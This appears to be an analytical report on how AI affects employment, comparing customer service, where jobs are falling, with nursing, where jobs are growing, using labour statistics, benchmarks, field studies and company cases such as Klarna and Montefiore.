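Studies that measure who uses AI mostly find small effects on the labour market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official employment records. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, they found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. In the United States, where surveys find that close to half of workers use AI, Jonathan Hartley and colleagues also found small effects. These results are hard to reconcile with mass displacement, but the Danish data stop before the large improvements in AI agents, and a survey of people with jobs would miss those who never got one.

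Official US records give some support to the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Census Bureau paper that finds a similar pattern by age and industry. They also cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations.

Anthropic used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30 per cent who had none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic estimates that it could have detected a change of about one percentage point. It also found that the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14 per cent compared with 2022, though this was only just statistically significant. Someone who fails to find a first job may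 go back to college or stop looking, and so not be counted as unemployed.

Some forecasts are far more dramatic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. Those five years are not up, so current unemployment can't refute his forecast, but the evidence so far supports concern about entry-level hiring much better than concern about general unemployment.

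### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives the firm's latest figures for AI. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, 28 per cent of all cuts that month and more than sixteen times the number attributed to AI in October. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which is 21 per cent of the total and roughly one for every thousand US jobs.

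The figures vary too much to show a trend. Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) reports that AI was the most common reason for cuts in the first half of the year, with 101,743. Subtracting that and November's figure from the total leaves fewer than 20,000 for July to October combined. The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) reports that by October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the leading reason for the year.

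Total job cuts have meanwhile fallen. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 through November, 41 per cent fewer than a year earlier, when government cuts were unusually large. Some of the jobs in the latest count may last for years. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

Employers' explanations are weak evidence of what caused the cuts. TechEquity argues that many companies were correcting for overhiring during the pandemic, or trying to impress investors, and blamed AI. Replacing staff with AI sounds more modern than cutting jobs because sales are poor. But the count can also be too low, because a firm that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. If the Stanford study is right that AI mainly reduces hiring, most of its effect would never appear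 in the count.

### Three occupations as a test

In September 2025 Altman predicted that AI would take over customer support by phone and computer, but that nurses would keep their jobs. Customer service and nursing differ in several ways that could affect whether AI replaces workers, and teaching falls somewhere between them.

| | Physical work | Licence | Value people place on a human |
|---|---|---|---|
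| Customer service | Very little | Rarely needed | Depends on the problem |
| Nursing | A great deal | Required | High |
| Teaching | Some, mainly being in the room | Usually required in state schools | High, especially for young children |

When a job includes physical work, software without a robot can save only some of the hours. A licensing rule can keep a person in the job even when software could do it. If people want a human, an employer who replaces one with software may lose customers or face objections from parents.

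Comparing customer service with nursing can't show which of the three factors matters most, because nursing has all of them and customer service has hardly any. Teaching helps a little, because software can deliver a lesson or mark homework without a body. If teachers' jobs prove as secure as nurses', physical work is probably not the whole explanation.

Headcounts alone would also be a poor test of Altman's forecast. Nursing could grow because the population is ageing, as radiology did, even while AI took over some of each nurse's work. Customer service could shrink because companies moved the work abroad or made fewer faulty products. To measure AI's effect on jobs, researchers need to know how many human hours each enquiry, patient or class takes, and whether the volume of work has changed.

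## Customer service

Customer service is a good test of Altman's forecast because so much of the work happens by phone and computer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 2,595,750 customer service representatives in the United States in May 2025, about one worker in sixty, with average pay of $46,590 a year. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines the job as giving "basic or scripted information" in answer to routine enquiries, and sometimes handling complaints. The definition excludes people who mainly do sales, repairs or technical support.

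Employers usually ask for a high school diploma and train new staff for two to four weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. Work that a newcomer can learn from a script in a month is easier to move abroad or automate. But about 15 per cent of representatives work in retail, where some spend hours on their feet helping customers in person.

### Four kinds of contact

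A contact is one customer getting in touch about one problem. Contacts differ greatly in how much a machine would have to do.

| Contact | Example | What the work requires |
|---|---|---|
| Routine query | "Where is my parcel?" | Finding an answer the company already has |
| Account change | Cancelling a subscription | Checking who the customer is and altering a record |
| Complaint | A customer billed twice who has already called three times | Working out what went wrong and what would be fair |
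| Exception | A widow who wants to close her husband's account but lacks the usual documents | Authority to depart from the rules |

A contact can also change type. For example, a customer who asks where a parcel is may complain after hearing the answer.

Older chatbots mostly gave out information. An AI agent can also act on the company's systems. Suppose a customer wants to return some shoes:

1. The language model works out what the customer wants and asks for anything missing, such as the order number.
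2. Software around the model confirms the customer's identity and retrieves the order and the returns policy.
3. The model compares the request with the policy.
4. If the policy allows the return, the model sends a command to the order system, which issues a postage label and a refund.
5. If the customer has missed the deadline, or the model can't tell, it passes the conversation to a person with a summary.

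A mistake in the fourth step is worse than a badly worded answer, because the company has paid out money or changed the wrong account. Companies can limit what the agent may do without approval, but each limit sends more contacts to staff, and those contacts are harder on average. A document from the National Academies describes this division of labour, in which chatbots sort enquiries by topic and complexity so that staff can concentrate on the difficult ones. According to the document, companies may also need fewer representatives to serve a growing number of customers.

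### Why a resolution rate overstates the work replaced

Companies that sell or use AI agents often report a resolution rate, the share of customer contacts that the agent closes without a human employee. A deflection rate is the share that never reach an employee, whether or not the customer got what they wanted. Both rates can overstate how much paid work AI replaces, because they count contacts rather than staff time, and the contacts that AI closes most often are the short ones.

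A hypothetical company with 10,000 contacts a month shows the difference.

| Contact | Number | Minutes each for a person | Closed by AI | Human minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine query | 6,000 | 3 | 5,400 | 16,200 |
| Account change | 2,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Complaint | 1,500 | 15 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Exception | 500 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 6,500 | 23,700 |

The company can truthfully report a resolution rate of 65 per cent. Without AI, though, its staff would have spent 67,500 minutes on these contacts, so AI has saved only 35 per cent of their time. If a fifth of the customers in each "closed" group come back and speak to a person, the saving falls to 28 per cent.

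Even that may be too high. Some customers ask a chatbot things they would otherwise have looked up on the website, so those chats don't replace a representative's work. Others give up. But an AI agent can also save time on contacts it fails to close, by collecting the details before a person takes over.

Response speed is an even worse guide, because software replies immediately whether or not the reply is useful. Companies have reported response times about 40 per cent shorter after deploying conversational AI, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

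### Studies of AI that helps representatives

The best controlled evidence concerns AI that advises a human representative. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support staff, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' questions about software. An AI assistant suggested replies during each chat, which the representative could use, edit or ignore. The company gave staff the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare staff who had it with staff who did not yet have it.

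The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14 per cent on average. Novices and weaker performers gained much more, about a third, while the most experienced staff gained little. According to the economists, the assistant had learned from past conversations what the best representatives say, and passed it on to people who had not yet worked it out.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that representatives in the lowest-performing fifth followed the AI's suggestions 39 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent in the highest-performing fifth. The best staff may follow fewer suggestions because they already know what to say, although they might also be ignoring some good ones.

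*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* takes the study of 5,000 staff as a sign that AI in customer service complements human judgement and does not replace it. The study can't show that, because the company kept a person in every conversation. Nor does helping workers protect their jobs. If each person resolves 14 per cent more issues an hour and the number of issues stays the same, the company needs about 12 per cent fewer hours:

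1 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 0.88

Demand for customer service is unlikely to grow enough to offset the job losses. If service were cheaper to provide, companies might answer some people who now give up in the queue, but few customers want to contact customer service more often.

The large gain for novices could also affect who gets the work. An employer that can train beginners quickly has less reason to pay for experience, and may find it easier to move jobs to a country with lower wages. A tool that helps a representative in Manila can therefore also lead to a representative in Texas losing her job.

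Neither study measures how many customer contacts AI could handle on its own. Most evidence on that comes from benchmarks and companies' reports of their own results.

### A benchmark for AI agents

Researchers at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, published a benchmark called τ-bench (tau-bench) in 2024. It resembles the shoe example above. A language model plays the customer, and the AI agent being tested has to follow a written policy and use tools to change records in a retail or airline database. The agent passes if the database ends up as it should, so an agent that is polite but issues the wrong refund fails.

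The benchmark also measures consistency. Its score pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times out of k, averaged over all the tasks:

pass^k = average of p^k

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task. Consistency matters because a company faces the same request thousands of times, and correct answers to other customers don't help the one who gets a wrong answer. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. Its pass^8 score, which measures how often it succeeds in all eight attempts at the same task, was below 25 per cent in the retail section.

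Models have since improved greatly. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 92 per cent on the retail section of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and about 99 per cent on its section about telephone and internet service. These are the developer's own figures, and as average success rates they leave much uncertain about consistency. With a 92 per cent average, the model's pass^8 score could be anywhere from about half, if it had the same chance of success on every task, to 92 per cent, if it always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the rest.

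The second pattern would be much easier for a company to manage, because the company could learn which requests to send to people instead of having someone check everything, as unpredictable failures require.

High benchmark scores are strong evidence that AI can now handle ordinary customer service. But the simulated customers have a defined problem, and the benchmark's designers have already decided the right outcome. In real customer service, many complaints and exceptions are difficult because nobody has yet decided what the right outcome is.

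### What happened at three companies

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known early claim in February 2024, when it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Both figures came from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and so had a reason to look efficient. The 700 was an estimate of equivalent work, not a count of people dismissed. Because Klarna bought much of its support from outsourcing firms, many of the people affected would not have been on its payroll.

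In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept the assistant, which critics of AI often leave out, and by November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff. Klarna seems to have misjudged how many people it still needed, rather than whether AI could do a large share of the work.

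Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American business software company Salesforce, said in a 2025 podcast interview that AI agents had allowed him to cut the support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000. The company then explained that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into other jobs, such as sales. Those moves account for only a small part of the reduction of about 4,000, and Salesforce did not publish a breakdown of the rest. Salesforce also sells these AI agents, so the claim promoted its own product. The reduction may be real, but outsiders can't tell how much of it AI caused.

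In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the 45 people stay. The bot may well have answered thousands of calls, but the bank was wrong to infer that fewer calls would reach its staff. Companies that rely on deflection rates can easily make the same mistake.

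More companies are making cuts of this kind. *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* (O'Sullivan, 2024) reports that Uber has announced it will cut 10 per cent of its customer service jobs and gave embracing AI as one reason. Uber's other reasons were simpler operations and more in-person collaboration, neither of which requires AI.

### The fall in employment

The occupation as a whole is shrinking. Employer surveys by the Bureau of Labor Statistics give these totals:

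| May of | Customer service representatives | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,833,250 | |
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | +0.9% |
| 2024 | 2,725,930 | −4.6% |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | −4.8% |

The number of jobs fell by 130,180 in the last of these years, while total US employment grew by 0.8 per cent. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI* reports the fall correctly, but Futurism mistakenly attributed the 4.8 per cent fall to sales representatives. The large group of representatives who sell non-technical goods for wholesalers and manufacturers shrank by only 2.3 per cent.

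The two falls together come to about 263,000 jobs, or 9 per cent. That is far too many to be sampling error, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at around 14,000 jobs for the 2023 total. But the Bureau does not encourage comparing these totals over time. Each one pools six half-yearly samples from the previous three years, so estimates for consecutive years share four of their six samples. A sudden change in how employers staff call centres would therefore appear gradually, which makes the survey better evidence that employment fell than of when it fell.

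The Daily Herald's headline refers to 18 occupations that the Bureau named in 2024 as likely to be affected by AI. Excluding medical secretaries, combined employment in these occupations fell by 1.6 per cent in the year to May 2025. Customer service accounts for well over four-fifths of the net loss, so the group figure adds little to what the customer service figure already shows.

Medical secretaries, the occupation left out, gained about 131,000 jobs, almost exactly as many as customer service lost. Like customer service workers, they spend much of their time answering questions, making bookings and updating records, but their industry is growing quickly. As with radiologists, demand can matter more than how much of the work AI could do.

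### Offshoring, self-service and the end of the pandemic boom

Employers had several ways to cut customer service jobs before language models were any good at the work, including hiring contractors abroad. In the Philippines, where call centres are a major industry, the outsourcing trade association IBPAP counted 1.7 million workers in 2023 and 1.82 million in 2024. The gain of 120,000 is close to the American loss over roughly the same period. This may be a coincidence, because the Philippine total includes accounting and other office work, and many of the customers are outside the United States. Still, employment there grew while the American occupation shrank, which is what offshoring would produce and is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI was already eliminating call centres everywhere.

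Employment at American call-centre contractors also began to fall early. In business support services, the industry that includes them, customer service employment fell 12 per cent, from 307,110 in May 2020 to 269,120 in May 2023, while the occupation as a whole grew slightly. ChatGPT had been public for only six months by the end of that period. By 2025 the industry employed roughly 210,000 representatives, based on the share given by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The decline was therefore already under way by 2023 and has since sped up. Offshoring and AI could both have contributed to the faster decline, since contractors handle much of the simple work that is easiest to move or automate.

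Offshoring can't be the whole story, because some jobs that have to be done on the spot are disappearing too.

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order clerks | 83,420 | 75,200 | −9.9% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 127,440 | 118,710 | −6.9% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 964,530 | 910,180 | −5.6% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,725,930 | 2,595,750 | −4.8% |
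| Hotel desk clerks | 261,430 | 261,420 | 0.0% |

Receptionist jobs are hard to move overseas, yet they declined slightly faster than customer service representative jobs. Order clerk and reservation agent jobs declined faster still, and customers have been ordering goods and booking flights online for more than twenty years. This suggests that self-service explains much of the decline. However, its effect is hard to separate from that of AI, because a company can put a language model inside the same app that customers already use to track a parcel.

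The remaining rival explanation is that companies are reversing their pandemic hiring. Online shopping, delayed deliveries and cancelled travel gave people many reasons to call, and companies hired staff to answer. FRED's *Employed full time* series, which comes from the government's survey of households, fits this explanation well. The number of full-time representatives rose from 1,863,000 in 2021 to 2,157,000 in 2023, then fell to 1,936,000 in 2024 and 1,928,000 in 2025. That fall reversed more than three-quarters of the earlier rise, but the total is still above its 2021 level.

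The employer survey gives this explanation much less support. It shows hardly any growth in employment between 2020 and 2023, and by 2025 employment was 8 per cent below its 2020 level, so the end of temporary hiring does not explain the whole fall. One survey covers only full-time workers while the other includes part-timers, and the employer survey's three-year samples could have smoothed out a short boom. Pandemic hiring plausibly explains some of the decline, but the surveys disagree too widely to establish how much.

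### How much of the decline AI explains

AI could have caused all of last year's fall in employment. If an assistant lets a company do the same work with 12 per cent fewer hours, giving it to two in five representatives within a year would reduce employment by about 4.8 per cent, provided the volume of work stayed the same and companies cut staff to match. AI that closes contacts by itself would need to take over only about one human minute in twenty to have the same effect. This does not establish that AI was the cause, because offshoring or better websites could also have removed that much work.

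The timing is a reason to doubt that AI was the main cause at first. If it had been, the losses should have grown as the models improved. But in the employer survey, the fall in the year to May 2024 was as large as the fall in the next year, although AI agents were much weaker in the first year and Klarna's assistant was only a few months old by the end of it. In the household survey, nearly all of the fall came by 2024. The overlapping samples could hide some acceleration in the employer survey, but they can't explain the household figures.

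Pay data are also inconclusive. Across 321 occupations, Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) found that real wages grew more slowly after 2023 where people use AI most, but it found no detectable effect on employment. In customer service, by contrast, the median hourly wage rose by 13 per cent between May 2023 and May 2025, about twice as fast as prices, while the number of jobs fell. The lowest-paid jobs may have disappeared first, since call-centre contractors pay less than most employers, and that would raise the median even if nobody's pay increased.

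According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts customer service in its highest class of exposure to AI, but the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that these classes are not estimates of how many workers AI will replace. So nobody can yet give a defensible estimate of how many of the 263,000 lost jobs were lost because of AI. AI probably accounts for some of them, since companies such as Salesforce describe letting their teams shrink as AI took over some of the work, but it is unlikely to account for all of them, given how early the decline began.

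The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts a mild decline, with the occupation losing 141,800 jobs, about 5 per cent, between 2025 and 2035. It expects automated systems to take on more tasks gradually, while some companies keep in-house staff for complex enquiries such as refunds. Only cashiers and general office clerks lose more jobs in the Bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. At last year's pace, though, the ten-year loss would take about thirteen months. The forecast can be right only if the decline slows sharply, and current AI agents give little reason to expect that. The Bureau explains in *Employment Projections* (2026) that it adjusts for new technology conservatively, for example when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change, so its forecast is likely to lag behind a fast-moving technology.

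Most of the decline could happen without layoffs if employers stopped replacing people who left, as the imaginary tax firm did. The Bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year even as the occupation shrinks, because so many people retire or leave for other work. Last year, employment fell by less than half that number.

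## Nursing

Altman expected nurses to keep their jobs, and so far they have. US employers had 3,175,390 registered nurses on their payrolls in May 2023 and 3,379,720 in May 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures republished in WageDex's *Registered Nurse Job Outlook* (2026). That is a rise of 6.4 per cent over the same two years in which customer service lost 9 per cent of its jobs. As with radiologists, an ageing population could explain the growth, so what nurses do during a shift is a better guide to how much of their work AI could take over.

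### What a shift consists of

About 59 per cent of American nurses work in hospitals, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*. For *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?* (2026), Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues had observers follow nurses through 177 complete shifts on 13 medical and surgical wards in Italy. The shares of time below come from that study's totals. The legal column describes usual practice in the United States, though rules vary by state.

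| Work | Share of time | What could take it over | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and giving medicines | 16% | A robot, with software to check doses | Mostly for licensed staff |
| Measuring vital signs | 8% | Sensors, for some readings | Assistants may measure, but nurses interpret |
| Admitting, discharging and talking with patients | 6% | Software, for routine explanations | Nurses assess patients |
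| Washing patients | 4% | A robot | None (assistants often do it) |
| Other bedside care | 15% | A robot | Depends on the task |
| Records and documentation | 9% | Software | A nurse answers for the record |
| Handovers, ward rounds and talking with colleagues | 11% | Software, for summaries | Nurses answer for the care plan |
| Organising, delegating and training | 10% | Software, in part | Nurses answer for what they delegate |
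| Walking, waiting, interruptions and breaks | 21% | A delivery robot, for some errands | None |

Nurses spend roughly 43 per cent of their time on hands-on bedside work. They spend another 36 per cent handling information or talking to people, and software could take over some of that. Nearly all customer service work is of this second kind.

The table has no row for comforting patients, because nurses mostly do it while doing something else. A nurse who washes a frightened patient can reassure him and may also notice that he has a new sore or no longer knows what day it is. A robot that could only wash him would save the minutes recorded for washing, but it would not reassure him or notice these changes. The tasks are also very short. The average activity in the Italian study lasted just over two minutes, and *How much time do nurses have for patients?*, an older Australian study, counted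 72 tasks an hour.

Other studies give very different shares. Ivziku and colleagues cite an American study of 767 nurses, published in 2008, in which nurses spent 35.3 per cent of their time on documentation. Estimates of direct care range from about 20 to 54 per cent, partly because researchers define it differently, as the Turkish study *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* points out. The Italian observers also worked only on weekdays and never at night. The documentation figure matters most here because documentation is the task for which hospitals can most easily buy software.

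Licensing laws protect less of nurses' work than the table may suggest. A state usually requires a licensed nurse to assess patients and plan their care, but software can draft the plan if a nurse checks it and takes responsibility. Oregon, for example, also certifies medication aides to give medicines. Licensing laws therefore require a hospital to have some nurses but don't set the number.

### Software that writes the notes

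Ambient AI listens to a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a note for the record. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* compared the three months before clinicians got such a tool with the three months after. Among the 92 clinicians with usable data, the average time spent on notes fell 14.5 per cent, from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. The notes got longer, and the clinicians spent as much time on records outside working hours as before.

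The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a larger study across several sites, in which clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes on records for every eight hours of scheduled patients, just under 3 per cent of their working time. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, so some of the time saved went into more work.

Most of this evidence comes from outpatient clinics, where a doctor has one conversation and writes one note. Ward nurses make dozens of short entries, such as a pulse, a pain score or the amount a patient has drunk, many of which nobody said aloud. A tool that listens to conversations may save them much less time.

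Researchers in Singapore have tested a version for nurses, but for writing incident reports. In *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, supervisors describe an accident aloud and the software drafts the report, leaving a visible gap where a safety-critical detail is missing. The study measures whether the reports improve, so it does not show that nurses save time.

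Someone also has to check the drafts, because the software sometimes invents details or leaves them out. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments, found that clinicians finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted and 6 hours earlier for those they sent home. But it also reports that they had a new duty to review, edit and legally sign what the software wrote.

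### Early-warning systems

The best trial result for an AI tool in nursing comes from CONCERN, an early-warning system that researchers at Columbia University helped develop. When experienced nurses sense that a patient is getting worse, they check on the patient more often and write more notes, sometimes before the patient's blood pressure changes. CONCERN looks for this pattern in the content and timing of nurses' records. Every hour it rates each patient green, yellow or red, and the whole team can see the rating.

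In the trial, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use CONCERN or continue as usual. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the trial covered 33,024 hospital stays with the system and 27,869 without it. At any given point in a stay, patients in the CONCERN group were about 36 per cent less likely to die. Liu, in a summary for JournalFeed, gives a hazard ratio of 0.64, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.78. Stays in the CONCERN group were also about a tenth shorter. Patients in that group were about 25 per cent more likely to have an unexpected transfer to intensive care, which may mean that staff acted sooner.

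This is a large effect for a coloured icon on a screen, and the system's developers also ran the trial, so an independent repeat would be valuable. If the result holds up, it is a reason to keep nurses. Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, says in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. With fewer nurses, CONCERN would have fewer observations to work from. Software that writes nurses' notes could cause a similar problem, because the timing of the entries might no longer show which patients the nurses were worried about.

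Early-warning systems can also work badly. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital. It missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Answering that many false alarms takes up nurses' time. The tool's maker, Epic, has since revised it.

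### Telephone agents

Hospitals often want someone to phone discharged patients to ask about symptoms and check that they are taking their medicines. Hippocratic AI, a Californian company, sells AI agents that make these calls and pass worrying answers to a human nurse. In 2024 it advertised them at $9 an hour. The median American nurse earned $46.90 an hour in May 2025, so the agents could appeal to a hospital's finance department even if they did the job much less well than a nurse.

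The main evidence for the agents' safety comes from the company. In 2025 it reported a test in which more than 6,000 licensed clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, judged about 307,000 simulated calls. It said the accuracy of the medical advice had risen from about 80 per cent to 99.38 per cent over successive versions. If that means the other 0.62 per cent of calls contain wrong advice, there would be about 6,200 such calls in every million. The company says that none of the latest version's errors threatened severe harm. However, nurses playing patients know how to describe a symptom, while real patients may be deaf, confused or unwilling to admit that they have stopped taking their pills. The test also did not compare the agents with nurses making the same calls, so it can't show whether patients would be better or worse off with the agents.

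The effect on jobs depends on who made the calls before. If nobody did, the hospital has added a service and no nurse has lost work. Patient teaching is similar. *Understanding Nursing Workflow for Inpatient Education Delivery* (Baker, Magee and Smith, 2019), a study done in preparation for teaching diabetes patients with a tablet computer, reports that nurses are responsible for teaching but often have no time for it. But if a hospital employs nurses to make calls all day, their work has more in common with customer service than with ward nursing.

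In many American hospitals, a "virtual nurse" is a licensed nurse who admits and discharges patients by video from another building. *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care* uses a 24-hour time study in Singapore to look for ward tasks that could go to a virtual nursing role. Virtual nursing of this kind changes where nurses work and could reduce how many a ward needs, without any AI doing the nursing.

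### Robots

Hospital robots mostly carry things. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing*, a study of rural clinics in Bavaria, cites an estimate that transport takes 10.5 per cent of nurses' time. A delivery robot can do part of this work, such as fetching food and medicines, but it can't take patients to scans.

The Taiwanese company Foxconn says that Nurabot, its robot for delivering medicines and supplies on wards, could reduce nurses' workload by up to 30 per cent. If transport takes about a tenth of nurses' time, a robot that did all of it would save only about a third of that. To reach 30 per cent, Nurabot would also have to do a good deal of other work, or be in a hospital where nurses spend far more of the day on errands.

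Better evidence about jobs comes from Japanese nursing homes, which have used robots for longer to help lift and monitor residents. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used regional differences in government subsidies to separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. But regular nurses' monthly pay fell, perhaps because they worked fewer night shifts. Japan had a severe shortage of carers, and the robots helped staff rather than working alone, so the study is weak evidence about a future robot that could wash and turn a patient by itself.

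### Could the time saved fill the shortage?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of nursing jobs will grow 5.6 per cent, from 3,465,400 in 2025 to 3,660,100 in 2035. These totals are higher than the payroll count because they include the self-employed and some other workers. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) lists registered nurses among the occupations that the Bureau expects to add the most jobs. The Bureau projects growth of 41 per cent, the fastest of any occupation, for nurse practitioners, who have more training and can often prescribe medicines.

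These projections are not evidence that nursing jobs are safe from AI, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress at about its historical pace. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The projections don't show a shortage of nurses either, because the Bureau assumes that the supply of workers will match demand. It expects 180,800 openings for nurses a year, but about 89 per cent of these will come from people changing occupation or leaving the labour force.

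NSI Nursing Solutions, a recruitment firm, found in its 2025 survey of American hospitals that 9.6 per cent of registered nurse posts were vacant. The Health Resources and Services Administration, a federal agency, projected in 2024 that the United States would be short of 207,980 full-time registered nurses in 2037, or 6 per cent of the number it would need. It expected the gap to be 13 per cent outside metropolitan areas. The World Health Organization's *State of the World's Nursing 2025* counted 29.8 million nurses worldwide in 2023 and estimated a shortage of 5.8 million, which it projected would fall to 4.1 million by 2030.

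If AI saved hospital nurses a third of the time they spend on documentation, the time saved would depend heavily on which time study is right. The last two rows apply each saving to roughly 2 million US hospital nurses, all treated as full-time.

| | If documentation takes 9% of a shift | If it takes 35.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation in 100 twelve-hour shifts | 108 hours | 424 hours |
| Time freed if AI saves a third | 36 hours | 141 hours |
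| National equivalent in full-time nurses | 60,000 | 235,000 |
| National equivalent if AI saves only 14.5% | 26,000 | 102,000 |

On the Italian figure, the tool would free three shifts in every hundred, less than a third of the shortage projected for 2037. On the American figure, it would free nearly twelve, more than enough to cover the shortage. But a saving of a third is optimistic. Clinicians saved 14.5 per cent in outpatient appointments, and at that rate the tool would cover between about an eighth and a half of the shortage.

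Even these figures overstate the software's benefit, because the time it saves is spread over dozens of entries. Three per cent of a twelve-hour shift is about 22 minutes. If five nurses on a ward each gain 22 minutes, the ward still can't send one of them home, though they might all get a proper break. Nor can a hospital in Arizona transfer the time it saves to a clinic in rural Montana. In much of Africa, where the shortage is worst, many clinics still keep their records on paper, so such a tool would save less time there.

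### Lost jobs and worse jobs

Nurses' unions complain that hospitals will use AI to employ fewer nurses, and that it makes the remaining jobs worse by increasing each nurse's patient load or overriding nurses' judgement. The evidence for the second complaint is broader, though much of it comes from the unions.

The clearest dispute about lost jobs is at Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx. In 2026 it laid off twelve nurses who reviewed patients' files to show insurers that the patients' care was necessary. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that when the nurses came back from a strike in February, managers had them use software from Datavant. The nurses thought it was meant to clear the backlog. Managers told them to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal, and the nurses lost their jobs a few months later.

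Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) reports that Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". Montefiore described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork and did not say whether it uses AI. Marilyn Shuler, one of the twelve, wrote in Bronx Times' *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that’s not good for patients* that two doctors and AI software had taken over the work. If she is right, the software did not replace the nurses on its own. The nurses lost their jobs despite their licences and decades of experience. They worked at desks and read files, so their jobs had none of the physical care that makes ward nursing hard to automate.

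Twelve jobs are very few compared with 3.4 million, and a single disputed case can't show how common such layoffs are. Hospitals can also cut nursing without layoffs, by leaving posts empty and giving each nurse more patients. A nurse who looks after five patients during a twelve-hour shift might gain 22 minutes from AI. If her hospital then gives her a sixth patient, those 22 minutes cover only about 15 per cent of the care the new patient needs, so she must either work harder or give the other five less time. With the American figure for documentation, the saving would be about 85 minutes, which would still cover only about 59 per cent of that care.

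Treating the time nurses save on notes as spare capacity could be dangerous. In 2014 Linda Aiken and colleagues compared 300 hospitals in nine European countries and found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with a 7 per cent increase in the odds that a surgical patient would die within 30 days. The study was observational, so other differences between the hospitals might explain part of the increase, but it is a good reason to ask for proof that the time is spare before giving nurses more patients.

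National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, has objected to such software for about two decades, though it does not reject AI altogether. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, traces its objections to the electronic records that Kaiser Permanente introduced in California in 2004. Systems like these came to influence decisions that staff used to make, such as how many nurses a ward needs. In a union survey, many members disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and handover notes. The survey can't establish how often the software is wrong, since members who dislike it may be more likely to reply, but its results fit the sepsis tool's poor record.

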